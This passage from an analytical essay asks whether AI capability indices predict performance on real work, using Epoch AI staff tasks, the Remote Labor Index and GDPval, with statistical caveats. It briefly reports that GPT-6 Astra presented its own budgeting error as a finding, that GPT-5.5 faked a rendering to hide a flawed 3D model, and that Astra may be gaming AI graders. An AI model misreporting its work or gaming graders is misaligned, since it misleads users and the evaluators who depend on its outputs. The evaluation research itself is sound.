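The judge may also be a weak point. On the tests made from real prompts, one model had a statistically clear lead in 37 activities, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b was the leader in 35 of them. That is surprising in a group that includes o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and may reflect the judge's preferences in written answers more than the value of the work. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval tests advanced models better, since it requires tools and finished products such as a legal brief.

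### Matching capability profiles to jobs

*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) compares an AI system's capabilities with those the work requires, instead of testing models on an occupation's tasks. It defines 18 capabilities in four families: memory, executive control (managing attention and goals), understanding of objects and space, and social and communicative skills.

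To measure AI systems, they follow the ADeLe method. They use their own rubrics to rate benchmark questions from 0 to 5 on these capabilities, then infer each system's levels from its results.

Job requirements are measured less precisely. Ideally, someone would rate samples of real work with the same rubrics, but most roles have no suitable collection of samples. Prunty and colleagues therefore asked 410 employees in six occupational domains how important each capability is for their activities. The suitability score gives more weight to capabilities the employees consider important.

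How important an ability is to a job differs from the level of that ability the job requires. Suppose a job's importance weights are 0.5 for memory, 0.4 for communication and 0.1 for spatial understanding. A system with levels of 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5 has a weighted average of 4.1, so it looks slightly more suitable than a system with a level of 4 on everything, which averages 4.0. But if the job sometimes requires spatial understanding at level 2, the first system will fail those parts and the second won't. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't test whether a system meets such a threshold.

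Prunty and colleagues validated the capability estimates on synthetic agents, simulated test-takers whose true abilities they knew. Recovering those abilities shows that the estimation works, but not that a system with a higher suitability score does a job better. They offer the scores as a way to choose which uses to pilot, and say that the scores can't replace a pilot. The pilots would have to provide the comparison with actual performance.

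Their results also limit how much a profile can add to a general score. Across the six AI systems they profiled, differences between capabilities were larger than differences between model families, and workplace activities mostly drew on the same core capabilities. If the capabilities have similar weights across jobs, the systems will rank in a similar order for most jobs, much as they would on a single index. Profiles like these may be more useful for deciding which tasks to give to AI than which AI to use.

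### Work from Epoch AI's own staff

Epoch AI used a more realistic criterion by testing models on its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

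A model's score is the share of the requirements for an employee's work that its output meets. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. They were also close on the Epoch Capabilities Index, at 166 and 169, so the index roughly predicted their relative performance in this round.

The index predicted task performance much less well in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that these two newer models roughly tied on the index. But on staff tasks, which Epoch AI graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. None of the six models in that round met the employee standard on any task.

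Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Anthropic's model had gained 8 index points since October and 17 points on staff tasks, while OpenAI's model had gained about 5 index points and nothing on staff tasks. The rounds may not be strictly comparable, because Epoch AI removes tasks that models can do reliably. It had already dropped a basic chart task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

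A gap of 17 points on so few tasks is also uncertain. Suppose the November round had about as many tasks as October's 11, and the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks. The 95% interval for the average gap would then run from about 0 to 34 points, before allowing for disagreement between graders.

Some failures came from a kind of poor judgement that benchmarks rarely test. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token budget too small for the models it was evaluating, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work. They also warn that meeting 65% of the requirements doesn't mean being 65% of the way to automation, since the rest may be harder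 and someone still has to find and fix the mistakes.

A second factor, for software work, might have predicted the November gap, but it would have been wrong about the same two models a month earlier. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits the index by subject. On the estimates available at the time, GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A software factor would therefore favour Fable 5.1, which fits the November result, but the two models tied on staff tasks in October.

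The November models rank in the opposite order on other professional tests. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments, according to OpenAI figures reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Astra's pass rate on the legal test Harvey LAB-AA was more than twice Fable's. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) also ranked Astra first on their 206 professional tasks, in fields from chip design to law, but called it bad at software engineering.

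The kind of work probably explains part of this disagreement, and the grading may explain some of it too. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, suspects that Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. If so, it would do worse when people grade the work. This is only an impression, but researchers could test it by having people and AI judges grade the same outputs.

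### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index does have such a comparison. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that AI judges scored GPT-5.5 almost three times too high and Claude Opus 4.8 about two and a half times too high. Judging a 3D model properly requires opening it in the right software and inspecting the geometry, which AI judges do badly. GPT-5.5 once used an image generator to fake an attractive architectural rendering while its actual 3D model was flawed.

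The AI judges still ranked the models in the right order, which is reassuring for studies that rely on AI judges for rankings, including Wan and colleagues'. But they made the models look more alike. Human evaluators scored Opus 4.8 about 30% higher than GPT-5.5 (8.3% against 6.3%), while the AI judges' scores imply a lead of little more than 10%.

The human scores can also be compared roughly with the Epoch Capabilities Index. LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* gives Fable 5 an index score of 161, two points above GPT-5.5 Pro. The freelance scores for the newest models come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The figure for GPT-5 comes from a reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' article.

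| Model | Epoch Capabilities Index | Freelance projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150 | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153 to 154 | 1.25% |
| GPT-5.5 | 159 (Pro version) | 6.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 161 | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | About 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 169 | About 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 41.3% |

The index orders these models almost perfectly. The only reversal, between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, results from a difference of one project out of 240. But the models span more than a year of rapid progress, so nearly any measure that rises over time would order them well.

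Pairs of models with similar index scores are more informative, but the evidence from them is mixed. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 tie on both measures. Fable 5 was only two index points ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, yet it completed two and a half times as many projects as GPT-5.5. That difference of about 10 percentage points (95% interval 4 to 16) is too large to be chance in the choice of projects. The 22 projects on which Fable 5 has no score don't explain it either, because Fable 5 would still score 14.6% if it had failed them all. Some of the gap may be due to the index score being for GPT-5.5 Pro and the project score being for the ordinary version.

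The index predicts the level of the scores less reliably. A logistic curve through GPT-5 and Fable 5 predicts 11% for a model at 159, 3% to 4% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 52% for a model at 169. All three predictions are too high, the last by a factor of about 2.5. Epoch AI has also published a higher index score for Fable 5, 162.5, which lowers the last prediction to 40%, still nearly twice the actual result. A forecaster who used this curve in July would have expected freelance automation to come much faster than it did.

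Several things besides ability could have caused these errors. The index scores come from different months, and Epoch AI refitted the index in between. The software around the models also changed. In the July tests, the models worked in coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex CLI, extended so that the models could operate graphical programs.

Adding factors wouldn't necessarily help here. The Remote Labor Index is one of the tests that define the four-axis model's agentic axis, so a good match between the two would be weak evidence that the axis predicts freelance work.

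AI's measured success also depends heavily on the economic benchmark. Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, note that in early results AI won over half of GDPval comparisons in some occupations but completed under 3% of freelance projects. They attribute this gap partly to both benchmarks using custom-made tasks. Even if a factor ranked models correctly on both, an employer might not be able to use it to estimate how much of a job AI can do.

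Records from inside companies would be even closer to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that extrapolations based on the Epoch index greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. In OpenAI's data, the length of tasks that AI could complete at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Such records have their own bias, because employees choose what to delegate. If employees delegate messier tasks as models improve, the measured task length will grow more slowly than the models' ability.

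### What a few models can show

The November gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra can't refute the index, because it involves only two models. If real-work scores had a standard deviation of 25 points across a wide range of models and correlated with the index at 0.9, they would still have a standard deviation of about 11 points among models with the same index score. The difference between two such models would have a standard deviation of about 15 points, so a gap of 17 points would be unremarkable.

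Each of Epoch AI's rounds included six models, which is too few to estimate the correlation between the index and the staff tasks. If the correlation in a sample of six were 0.8, its 95% interval would run from about zero to 0.98. With 30 models, even a correlation of 0.5 would have an interval from 0.17 to 0.73. Many of the 30 would have to come from the same few months to separate ability from the general upward trend.

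Grading that much work by hand would be expensive, but researchers could test more models on fewer projects each. The Remote Labor Index uses up to 240 projects per model. Testing 30 models on the same random 50 projects would require 1,500 judgements, about as many as six full evaluations. Each score would be less precise, with a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points for a model that completes 20% of projects, but 30 models would be enough to check whether several factors, estimated without any economic benchmarks, predict performance on freelance work better than a plain average or the release date does.
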